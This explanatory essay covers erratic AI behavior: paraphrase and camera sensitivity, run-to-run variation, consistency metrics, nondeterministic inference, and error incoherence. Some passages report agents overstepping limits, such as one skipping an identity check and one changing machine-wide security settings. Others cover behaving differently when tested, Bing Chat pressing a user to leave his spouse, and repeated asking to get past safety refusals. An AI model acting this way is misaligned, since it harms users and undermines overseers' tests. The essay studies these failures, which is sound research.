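# Erratic behavior as a safety problem in itself

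## What counts as erratic behavior, and what is in dispute?

An AI system or a robot behaves erratically when its behavior changes greatly without a relevant change in its situation to explain it. For example, a chatbot might answer yes to a question and then no when the question is worded slightly differently, or a robot might pick up a ball and then miss it when the ball is put back in the same place. Engineers mostly worry about the possible consequences, such as wrong advice or an injury. It is harder to say whether erratic behavior is a safety problem when it has no such consequences, partly because people mean different things by the question.

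Two robot arms could deliver the same cup to the same place on a table in the same eight seconds, one moving smoothly and the other flicking its wrist left and right the whole way without spilling a drop. Is the twitching arm less safe? Most people would probably want to stand further away from it, but the arms are equal by the usual measure in robotics, the share of attempts that succeed.

Robot policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements, can have similar success rates but move very differently. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested learned policies on simulated two-armed tasks. On a box-packing task, a policy called π0.5 succeeded 54% of the time and one called ACT 48%, yet ACT moved with a quarter of the jerk, a measure of how abruptly a motion changes. *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept π0.5 as it was and changed only how a simulated arm joined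 one short plan of movement to the next. Three versions succeeded in 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.7% of attempts, while the jerk at the joins was 0.195, 0.090 and 0.141 respectively. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an operator who swaps one policy for another with the same success rate may change how the arm moves, and through what space, without noticing.

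### Three kinds of erratic behavior

Input sensitivity means behaving differently when inputs differ only in ways that should not matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer-service chatbot that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Robots that take spoken or written instructions can fail in the same way. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rephrasing the instructions lowered the success rate of a policy called π0.5 by 10.4 percentage points, and lowered the success rates of two versions of another policy by more than 56 points. Robots can also be sensitive to changes other than wording. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the task, the objects and the goal fixed in simulation and changed only the robot's set-up.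 When they moved the camera overlooking the scene, the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT fell from 96.6% to 59.0%, averaged over five sizes of displacement.

Run-to-run variation means behaving differently when given the same input again. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and denying it twice. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured this variation in a cheap tabletop robot arm trying to put a green ball in a basket from ten fixed starting arrangements. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on those arrangements, the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10.

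Jitter is rapid back-and-forth change in successive actions within one run. Zhan and colleagues explain one way it arises in robot arms. The policy generates a plan of 50 small movements from random noise, the arm carries out the first 10, and then the policy generates a new plan from fresh noise. If the arm can reach a cup well from either side, one plan may go left and the next right, making the arm reverse mid-reach.

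Language models do something similar. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3 models after each sentence of their written reasoning and forced an immediate answer. The answer might change from C to B and back to C, and such brief flips occurred about three times per piece of reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Chatbot users never see these flips, but they do see a chatbot drop a correct answer, return to it and drop it again when repeatedly asked "are you sure?" *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) records this kind of oscillation over eight rounds of challenges, some of which contained no new information.

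A system can have one of these faults without the others. OpenVLA-OFT is the clearest case. Lin and colleagues note that it produces its movements without random sampling, so the same images should yield the same commands, yet its success fell by more than a third when the camera moved. Removing run-to-run variation does not fix input sensitivity, either. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got a language model to produce bit-for-bit identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Such a model may still answer two paraphrases of a question differently, even though it answers each paraphrase the same way every time.

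However, the line between run-to-run variation and input sensitivity depends on what counts as input. *Retriever* (2026) restates the standard result that a policy that picks its actions at random is equivalent to a fixed rule with random numbers as an extra input. In chatbots, the extra input can be other people's prompts. A chatbot's output may vary even when its operator sets the model's "temperature", which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to servers that process prompts from different users in one batch. A different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change the choice of a word. The user sees this as run-to-run variation, but an engineer with the server logs sees it as sensitivity to other users' traffic, an input that ought to make no difference. The same ambiguity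 arises with robots. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) suggests that small changes in lighting or shadow between supposedly identical simulated runs may account for large swings in performance.

The cause of erratic behavior matters for repair, though it matters little to the customer whose refund the agent denied. Holding the random numbers constant won't stop a system from changing its answer when a word is replaced with a synonym.

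### Variation that is not erratic

An abrupt change in behavior is not erratic if there is a good reason for it, as when a robot arm stops because a child's hand has entered its path, or a chatbot revises its advice about a medicine after the user mentions a pregnancy. Datta and colleagues build the same distinction into their measurements, counting a flip that reverses within three sentences as instability and a lasting move to a new answer as a real change.

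Whether behavior counts as erratic depends on which features of a situation are relevant, and no neutral list of relevant features exists. When the camera is moved, the task looks the same to a person watching, but every pixel is different for a policy that learned from one camera position. The manufacturer might fairly reply that the manual specified where to mount the camera. Calling behavior erratic therefore means applying a standard for what should make a difference, and that standard comes from the purpose people have for the machine.

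A harder case is a system that behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise. Its behavior depends on a feature that should not matter, but anyone who knows the rule it follows can predict what it will do. The fault lies in the rule, so this is better described as systematic conditional behavior than as erratic behavior. The distinction is a matter of degree, because a deterministic program always follows some rule, and it depends on whether a person could state that rule in terms of meaningful features.

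The two can look much the same until someone finds the cause. In one of Cowling's experiments, a policy left the arm motionless in 106 of 110 attempts. The human demonstrations it had learned from began with a few seconds before the operator moved. After Cowling cut those seconds and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts.

### Consistency and predictability

The obvious opposite of erratic behavior is consistency, which here means behaving the same way in cases that are the same in every relevant respect. Language model researchers use the word in many other ways. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition. Some authors make up a definition to suit their task, some use a very broad one, and some give none. The definitions sometimes contradict each other.

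"Consistency" has several meanings in research on language models. Semantic consistency means giving the same answer to texts with the same meaning, and negational consistency means giving opposite answers to texts with opposite meanings. A model that answers "yes" to everything is therefore perfectly consistent in the first sense but fails in the second. Factual consistency, a term from research on automatic summaries, means agreement with a source document. A model that inserts the same invented fact into a summary a hundred times is factually inconsistent, even though its behavior is consistent in the ordinary sense. Moral consistency means that a model's values don't contradict each other across situations, and norm inconsistency means applying different norms to similar situations.

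The methods differ as well. Novikova and colleagues separate studies that vary the input, usually with paraphrases, from studies that repeat the same input and compare outputs. They warn that repeated sampling at a high temperature may exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce words it would rarely produce otherwise. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, groups both methods under "consistency". Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" only for repeated runs and call stability under paraphrase "robustness". Two laboratories can therefore both report that a model is consistent after measuring different things.

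Predictability is how well someone can foresee what a system will do, which is different from consistency. A tossed coin is as inconsistent as anything with two outcomes can be, but everyone knows its odds, and casinos make money from similar devices. A deterministic chatbot can be unpredictable even if it always gives the same response to the same prompt, because nobody may be able to guess how it will respond to a phrase it hasn't met before.

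The score that Rabanser and colleagues use for outcome consistency, meaning how uniformly an agent succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at the same task, helps to separate the two ideas. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task on which it always fails. A task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Now take two agents that both succeed 60% of the time overall. One always completes six particular tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, and it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, and it scores 0.04. An operator can keep the steady agent away from the four tasks it fails. With the other agent, the operator can budget for about four failures in ten but cannot know which ones they will be. That is still some predictability, and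 for some purposes it is enough. (Rabanser and colleagues themselves use "predictability" more narrowly, for how well an agent's stated confidence tracks its success.)

### Three claims about why it matters

People who think that erratic behavior is a safety problem may hold any of three positions, or several at once.

Proxy claim: erratic behavior matters as evidence of failures that nobody has seen yet.

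Causal claim: erratic behavior matters because it brings about bad effects, including effects on people who merely witness it.

Intrinsic claim: erratic behavior counts as a harm even when it has no bad effects.

The proxy claim is about correlation, so data can support or undermine it. Supporting it requires evidence that erratic systems fail more often later, or in other conditions, than steady systems with the same record so far. Some findings point that way. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that smoother robot motion is associated with task success. For language models, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites two studies in which inconsistent answers were a sign of hallucination (invented facts).

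But the correlation is loose, at least for robots. When Zhan and colleagues smoothed a robot arm's motion by averaging overlapping plans, they got by far the lowest jerk of any method they tried, 0.031, but also the lowest success rate, 82.7%. Averaging a plan to reach from the left with a plan to reach from the right can produce a motion that misses the object. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that 95.3% of π0.5's failures on one benchmark were episodes with little motion, so smooth movement there often meant that the robot had stalled. Because jerk can be a useful warning sign in only some settings, anyone who relies on the proxy claim has to show that it holds for their system.

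To test the causal claim, a researcher would have to hold the task's outcome fixed, vary only how erratic the machine is, and look for effects elsewhere, such as wear in the gears, stress in a bystander, or a user who stops relying on good advice. Rabanser and colleagues point to an effect on institutions, since an airline that refunds one customer and refuses another in identical circumstances risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Novikova and colleagues list frustration and conflicting information among the drawbacks of inconsistency, but add that inconsistent answers may also lead users to think harder and check more. The causal claim therefore depends on the balance of good and bad effects, which could differ between a tutor and a surgical robot.

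Experiments cannot establish that erratic behavior is a problem in itself, because they detect effects and the claim is that the behavior would be a problem even if it had none. Defenders of the claim need an argument instead, which might start from a principle, such as that like cases deserve like treatment whether or not anyone suffers from the difference, or from an account of harm on which a person can be harmed without ending up worse off. Opponents can answer that calling something harm when nobody loses anything misuses the word.

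### Two meanings of "independent of outcomes"

All three claims can sound like the statement that erratic behavior is a problem "independent of outcomes". That phrase can mean that no accident occurred, or that there was no effect of any kind, such as injury, wear, a startled bystander, or a higher chance of trouble later.

Another example from Rabanser and colleagues illustrates the weaker meaning, though it involves a broken rule rather than erratic behavior. A customer-service agent is supposed to verify every caller's identity. When one caller volunteers a booking reference, the agent skips the check and changes the booking. The caller turns out to be the rightful account holder, so no harm is done, but the skipped check is still a safety problem because a stranger who guesses a booking reference could get through the same way. The agent was unsafe "regardless of the outcome" in the sense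 that no accident occurred, but the whole reason for concern is still a possible outcome, a stranger changing someone else's booking.

The proxy claim works this way. It can make the twitching arm a safety problem today, even if no cup has broken, but it does not imply that the twitching is a harm. The causal claim can go a little further, since a bystander who flinches at every twitch has already suffered something even if no cup ever falls. Only the intrinsic claim is independent of outcomes in the sense that it requires no effect of any kind.

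A good deal of disagreement comes from confusing behavior that hasn't caused an accident yet with behavior that has no effect at all. One person says that a twitching arm is unsafe whether or not it spills anything, and another replies that a twitch with no consequences hurts nobody. Both may be right, because only the second person is talking about a twitch that has no effect.

We can test whether they really disagree by removing the effects one at a time. Suppose engineers show that the twitching arm is no more likely to fail than the smooth one in any condition it will ever face. The proxy claim then gives no reason to object to the twitching. Suppose also that the arm's parts do not wear out faster, and that it works in a sealed room where nobody will ever see it or hear about it. Then the causal claim gives no reason either. Anyone who still thinks the arm does harm holds the intrinsic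 claim, and has to say who or what it harms.

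## How erratic are language models and AI agents?

A success rate cannot show whether a model is erratic, because it doesn't record whether the same tasks succeed each time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) distinguishes capability, measured by average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), from reliability, which concerns repeated use under stated conditions. To measure erratic behavior, researchers have to give a system the same task several times, or reworded versions of it, and compare the results.

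Rabanser and colleagues did this with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench puts the agent in an airline's customer-service department with a simulated customer and a database of bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

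Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions. The team set the temperature to zero where it could. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, don't offer that setting, so they ran on their default settings. The agents also received five paraphrases of each instruction, which another model, GPT-4o, wrote in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, the team made the agents' tools fail at random or changed the format of the data the tools returned.

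### The same task five times

Outcome consistency is the mean over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent that always solves the same 60 scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task has a true score of 0.04.

Five attempts per task won't usually give that 0.04, however. If the second agent succeeds four times out of five on a task, the estimate of *p* is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. If it succeeds all five times, the task scores 1. Luck in either direction can raise the score, but no result of five attempts can bring it below 0.04, so the agent's measured score averages about 0.23. In general, measuring with *K* attempts adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the expected score. With five attempts, even an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2, so that is the practical minimum.

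Over five attempts at each task, the steady agent solves the same 60 tasks every time and no others. The unsteady agent solves about 99 tasks at least once but only about 8 every time. A developer who reported only the best of five attempts at each task would make the unsteady agent look nearly perfect.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if, on a fifth of its tasks, four runs out of five ended one way and the fifth ended differently, while every other task came out the same way each time. It would score 0.55 if about 70% of its tasks split four to one like this.

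These scores depend partly on accuracy, so they need careful interpretation. The weakest agent succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the stronger agents, because an agent that nearly always fails gets the same result nearly every time. Whatever the pattern of its failures, an agent with an overall success rate *a* cannot have a true score below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.44 for the weakest agent and zero for one that succeeds half the time. It's fairer to compare agents of similar accuracy. Two agents on the dashboard had success rates of 50.3% and 49.9% but consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67, a real difference in steadiness that can't be seen from their success rates.

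Because of a mistake in the formula, the first version of the metric gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so a four-to-one split counted the same as a three-to-two split. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the Princeton team corrected it. The team also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark.

Some of the remaining variation may come from the test setup rather than the agents. GAIA's agents use the live web, which changes, and τ-bench's simulated customer is itself a language model whose wording may vary between runs. The reasoning models also ran with ordinary random sampling. But the other models ran at a temperature of zero, which the team warns probably makes them look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

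### Other ways in which agents vary

Agents may take different routes to the same result. Rabanser and colleagues compared which kinds of action an agent took across its five runs, and in what order. The agents were more consistent in their choice of actions (scoring 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order (0.58 to 0.78). The team concludes that agents know what to do but not when to do it. Part of the gap comes from how the measures are defined, since runs with the same sequence of actions always have the same mix, but not the reverse. Still, the variation in order would be inconvenient for an auditor who has to approve an agent's procedure, even if every run ends well.

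Rewording the instructions hurt agents' performance more than tool failures did. Most agents handled search timeouts and database errors well, but some became much less accurate when the instructions were in casual English. On the dashboard, agents' success rates with paraphrased instructions range from 76% to 96% of their rates with the original wording. Newer models generally did somewhat better.

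Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team suggests that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so have more ways to vary. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and some of the pattern may arise because weak models tend to fail every time. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, made a similar claim in *Nature* in 2024. The models of that time are now at least two years old, and the newer results don't support so general a claim, because calibration and robustness to changed conditions mostly improved with size.

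Variation would matter less if an agent could identify its failed runs. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but they improved less at giving lower confidence to the tasks they had failed. On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence predicted failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline that sent the cases with the lowest confidence to a human would therefore catch few of the mistakes.

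Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the combined reliability score rose slowly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The newest model tested came out in May 2026, so the results may not hold for later models.

### Will more capable models be consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs attention separate from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They add that agents will probably stay imperfect on benchmarks, since researchers write harder ones as models improve. They accept that a model that succeeded at everything would be perfectly consistent and need no separate measure, just as a classifier that never makes mistakes cannot make more of them about one group than another. But two imperfect models with the same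 accuracy can differ as the two 60% agents do, and engineers can put guardrails only around failures that recur in the same place. A model can also be accurate on a benchmark as written and much worse when someone rewords it.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests when the set of tasks is fixed. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.96, and the four most accurate agents on the dashboard have the four highest outcome consistency scores. If a company uses an agent only to reset passwords, the agent's inconsistency may largely disappear as models improve. But people tend to give better agents harder work, which brings their success rates back toward the middle of the range, where outcomes can vary most.

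How much erratic behavior matters also depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant loses a little time when one is bad, and someone using a chatbot to brainstorm may want different answers each time. But when an agent issues refunds without supervision, nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

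### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation in chatbots' answers is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer.

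A language model can give different responses to the same request even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

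The cause is the rounding error described earlier, which varies with the number of requests a server processes together. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a slightly different text.

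Repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines uses this to show that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, is not the main reason responses vary. Keeping the order of sums fixed made all 1,000 responses about Feynman identical, but in a separate speed test it increased the time to produce 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 42.

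Few people would call those 80 responses erratic, because Queens is in New York City. Differences in text are far more common than differences in substance. For an agent, though, a small early difference can matter a lot, since a slightly different search query may bring up different pages and lead to a different answer. This may be one reason agents were steadier on τ-bench, which allows a limited set of actions, than on the open web.

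Long conversations can have a similar effect, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Microsoft's Bing Chat became well known for this in 2023. Rabanser and colleagues recount how its personality drifted over long exchanges, from professing feelings to open hostility, and how it tried to persuade one user to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. *build for reliability*, by theworkingprototype, summarizes more systematic evidence from a study by Microsoft and Salesforce researchers. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, performance fell from around 90% to around 65% when the same tasks were spread over several turns. A fall in average performance is not the same as variation, but this one counts as input sensitivity if people are entitled to expect the same help whether they explain everything at once or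 bit by bit, and most people probably are.

### How much of the sensitivity to wording is real?

Until recently, most researchers treated sensitivity to wording as a weakness of the models. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index to measure it. They argued that users would prefer the less sensitive of two models with equal benchmark scores, because people can't be expected to find the best wording every time.

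But the grading method can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose the answer key has "car" and a model writes "automobile" in response to one version of a question. A program that looks for an exact match will mark the answer wrong, and the model will seem inconsistent. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, and compared rigid automatic grading with grading by another language model that judged the meaning of the answer. On a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under rigid grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of models, which had varied widely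 between versions under rigid grading, also became nearly stable.

This is good evidence that older studies exaggerated the problem. But wording may still make a large difference to individual answers, because those can change while the average stays the same. If a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the model's accuracy doesn't change.

This can be checked because Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, whether right or wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did. These results can be read as a sign that wording matters, since whether the model was right depended on the wording of the instructions for more than a quarter of the questions. They can equally be read as a sign that wording has little effect,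 which is how Hua and colleagues take them. A question falls in that quarter if even one of its 12 verdicts differs, so the chance that any single rewording changes the result is lower than a quarter. The models are also fairly old, and the newest is from April 2025.

The same two problems affect the paraphrase results for agents. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original instructions, so gains and losses on different tasks cancel out, and the scores may understate how much changed. Grading could have the opposite effect and make the change look larger than it is. Paraphrasing hurt several models noticeably on GAIA but hardly affected most leading models on τ-bench. The team attributes this to τ-bench leaving an agent less room to go wrong. But GAIA's grading also requires a nearly exact match to a short answer, whereas τ-bench checks whether the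 database ended up in the right state, which doesn't depend on phrasing. Some of GAIA's losses may therefore be correct answers in the wrong format.

### Refusals that change from one try to the next

Variation has more serious consequences when a model is deciding whether to help with something dangerous. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, then test them with a list of such requests, usually sending each one once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen 2026, first released in December 2025) tested four small open models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

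Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label over the 20 tries. Even at a temperature of zero, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests over five tries, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.

Some of those changes come from the labeling. Larsen found that the judge sometimes gave different labels to five identical responses from a model, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model at a temperature of zero. Other changes were only from a refusal to a hedged answer. If hedged answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with changing labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The headline figure is therefore too high for anyone who cares only about outright compliance, but substantial instability remains.

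The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below Larsen's threshold for stability, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The models seem to be least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. That is somewhat reassuring, though the pattern may not hold for larger models, which Larsen didn't test.

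### Why erratic behavior weakens safety tests

A safety test is useful because people can use it to predict how a system will behave later. One try is enough for a given request if the model always responds to it the same way, but otherwise it may be badly misleading. If a model refuses a certain request 98% of the time, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal. But someone who sends the request 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, because the chance of 100 refusals in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A tester would need about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

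Larsen recommends testing each request at least three times, and ten times or more before important decisions. For one of the models, a single try matched the most common label out of 20 tries 92.5% of the time, and ten tries matched it 97.8% of the time. But the most common label doesn't reveal rare failures. Ten tries would usually confirm "refusal" as the most common label for the model that refuses 98% of the time, even though a persistent user could get it to comply.

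Testing each request once gives a good estimate of the average failure rate if the list of requests is long, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed, the same problem as with the two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. Suppose two models each comply with 2% of harmful requests in such a test, and so get the same safety score. One may always comply with the same 2% of requests and never with the others, in which case its developers can find those requests and fix the problem. The other may have a 2% chance of complying with every request, in which case anyone willing to try 100 times will probably succeed with whatever request they choose.

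Larsen's four models fall between these extremes. In 13% of the combinations of model and request, the model fully complied at least once in 20 tries. For those combinations, the median number of tries a user would expect to need was two. Repeated asking is therefore a practical way around refusals for some requests, but it didn't work for most.

Repeating a test only addresses variation between runs. Input sensitivity is a larger problem, because nobody can test every way of phrasing a request. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. They started with ordinary tasks and used an automated search to find slightly different instructions, still harmless and realistic, that led an agent to do damage. In one example, a user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent changed the security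 settings for the whole machine.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found a harmful result in 72.5% of scenarios involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. The figures were 81.6% and 67.8% for OpenAI's Operator, and 85.0% and 86.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus was tested on a smaller sample. An automatic evaluator rated about 10% of scenarios for Haiku and about 15% for Opus as highly or critically harmful. The researchers had first run the original Haiku and Operator tasks five times each and kept only the tasks that never caused harm, so a tester who relied on those runs would have passed the agent on every task.

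The search was designed to find harmful behavior and could try up to ten rounds of changes per scenario, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Some of the harm may also have appeared more because the agents were run repeatedly than because the wording changed. Five runs without harm are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and an agent that misbehaved at random in one run out of ten would do so at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time. The evaluator also made mistakes. People who reviewed a sample of the cases it had flagged confirmed 79.5% of them.

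It's also debatable whether all of this behavior is erratic. The new instructions were often vaguer than the originals, and a vague request to clean up some files gives an agent less reason to leave the others alone. A careful human assistant would ask or choose the safer reading, but might well also behave differently after the change. The results do suggest that the weakness isn't limited to one model. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had confirmed as triggering harm in the Claude models and gave them to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the instructions led to harmful behavior in at least one of three runs.

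## Do AI systems fail through inconsistency or through wrong aims?

An agent that deletes the wrong files in one run out of ten has a different fault from an agent that deletes them every time. The agent that always deletes them may have learned a wrong aim, such as freeing disk space no matter what is lost, while the one that does so occasionally may have no settled aim about files at all. Safety researchers have given a lot of attention to wrong aims, because a very capable system that steadily pursued a goal its makers never intended could do enormous damage. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of language models' error is consistent.

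### Splitting error into two parts

Their method is a standard piece of statistics, the bias-variance decomposition. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 103, 105 and 107 grams on three weighings of a 100-gram weight. The readings average 105, so the scale has a bias of 5 grams. They also scatter around that average. The variance is their average squared distance from 105, which is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. The average squared error, measured from the true weight, is (9 + 25 + 49)/3, or about 27.7. That equals the squared bias of 25 plus the variance of 2.7, and the same sum works for any set of readings:

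error = bias² + variance

A cook can cancel the bias by subtracting 5 grams from every reading, but nothing so simple removes the scatter.

Statisticians usually apply this to a training method by retraining a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead gave a single trained model the same question at least 30 times and compared its answers with the correct one. They define the model's error incoherence as variance divided by error. For a set of questions, they total the variances and the errors separately before dividing. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its answers are right on average and all of its error comes from variation between them.

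Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can be high even for a model that hardly varies. A model with an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, has an error incoherence of 0.25. A model with an error of 0.02, of which 0.018 is variance, has an error incoherence of 0.9, although its variance is only about a third as large and its total error is a tenth as large.

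This is clearest on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and a failure counts as an error of 1, then the average error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, which equals *p*. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task therefore has an error incoherence of 0.6, and one with a 99% chance has 0.99, even though the second agent scores as very steady on outcome consistency.

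### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025, so the results are more than a year old. Two of the tests were multiple-choice: GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test from which the team used 5,700 questions. The team asked each question with ten different sets of example questions before it and sampled three answers per set. The measured variance therefore combines the effect of changing the examples with the variation between runs on the same prompt.

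Agents made 30 attempts at each of 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and automated tests checked their code. The researchers also asked models questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one question on almost every try, though the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable. Finally, they trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical surface by stepping downhill.

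On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Sohaib Imran, commenting on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this was trivially obvious, since models make more mistakes on more complex tasks. But variance doesn't have to make up a larger share of the error when models make more mistakes. On a single pass-or-fail task, that share equals the model's probability of success, *p*, so it falls as the task gets harder and is 0 for a model that always fails. The result was not guaranteed, because models could have responded to hard questions with the same misconception every time.

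The team also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Errors in the longer half were much more incoherent, though accuracy was about the same in both halves. This comparison holds the difficulty of the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the answer options, while a long one can support more of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Or a model may reason longer on the tries when no answer stands out.

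Another of the team's results makes it less likely that longer reasoning itself causes incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, which allows more reasoning on every question, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think a larger budget may give models more chances to correct themselves.

Averaging several answers worked better. The team sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias and variance are both 0.10 for single answers, error incoherence is 0.5. It drops to 0.2 with groups of four and to about 0.03 with groups of 32. Averaging is much less useful for actions than for answers, since an agent can't average actions such as sending an email.

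### Do more capable models fail less consistently?

The idea behind the study came from a blog post by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent things behave less coherently and ran a small survey to test this. Volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organizations. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent goal explains what something does. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organizations and AI models), higher intelligence rankings went with lower coherence rankings.

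Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and pointed out several weaknesses. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. An intelligent creature might also look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans.

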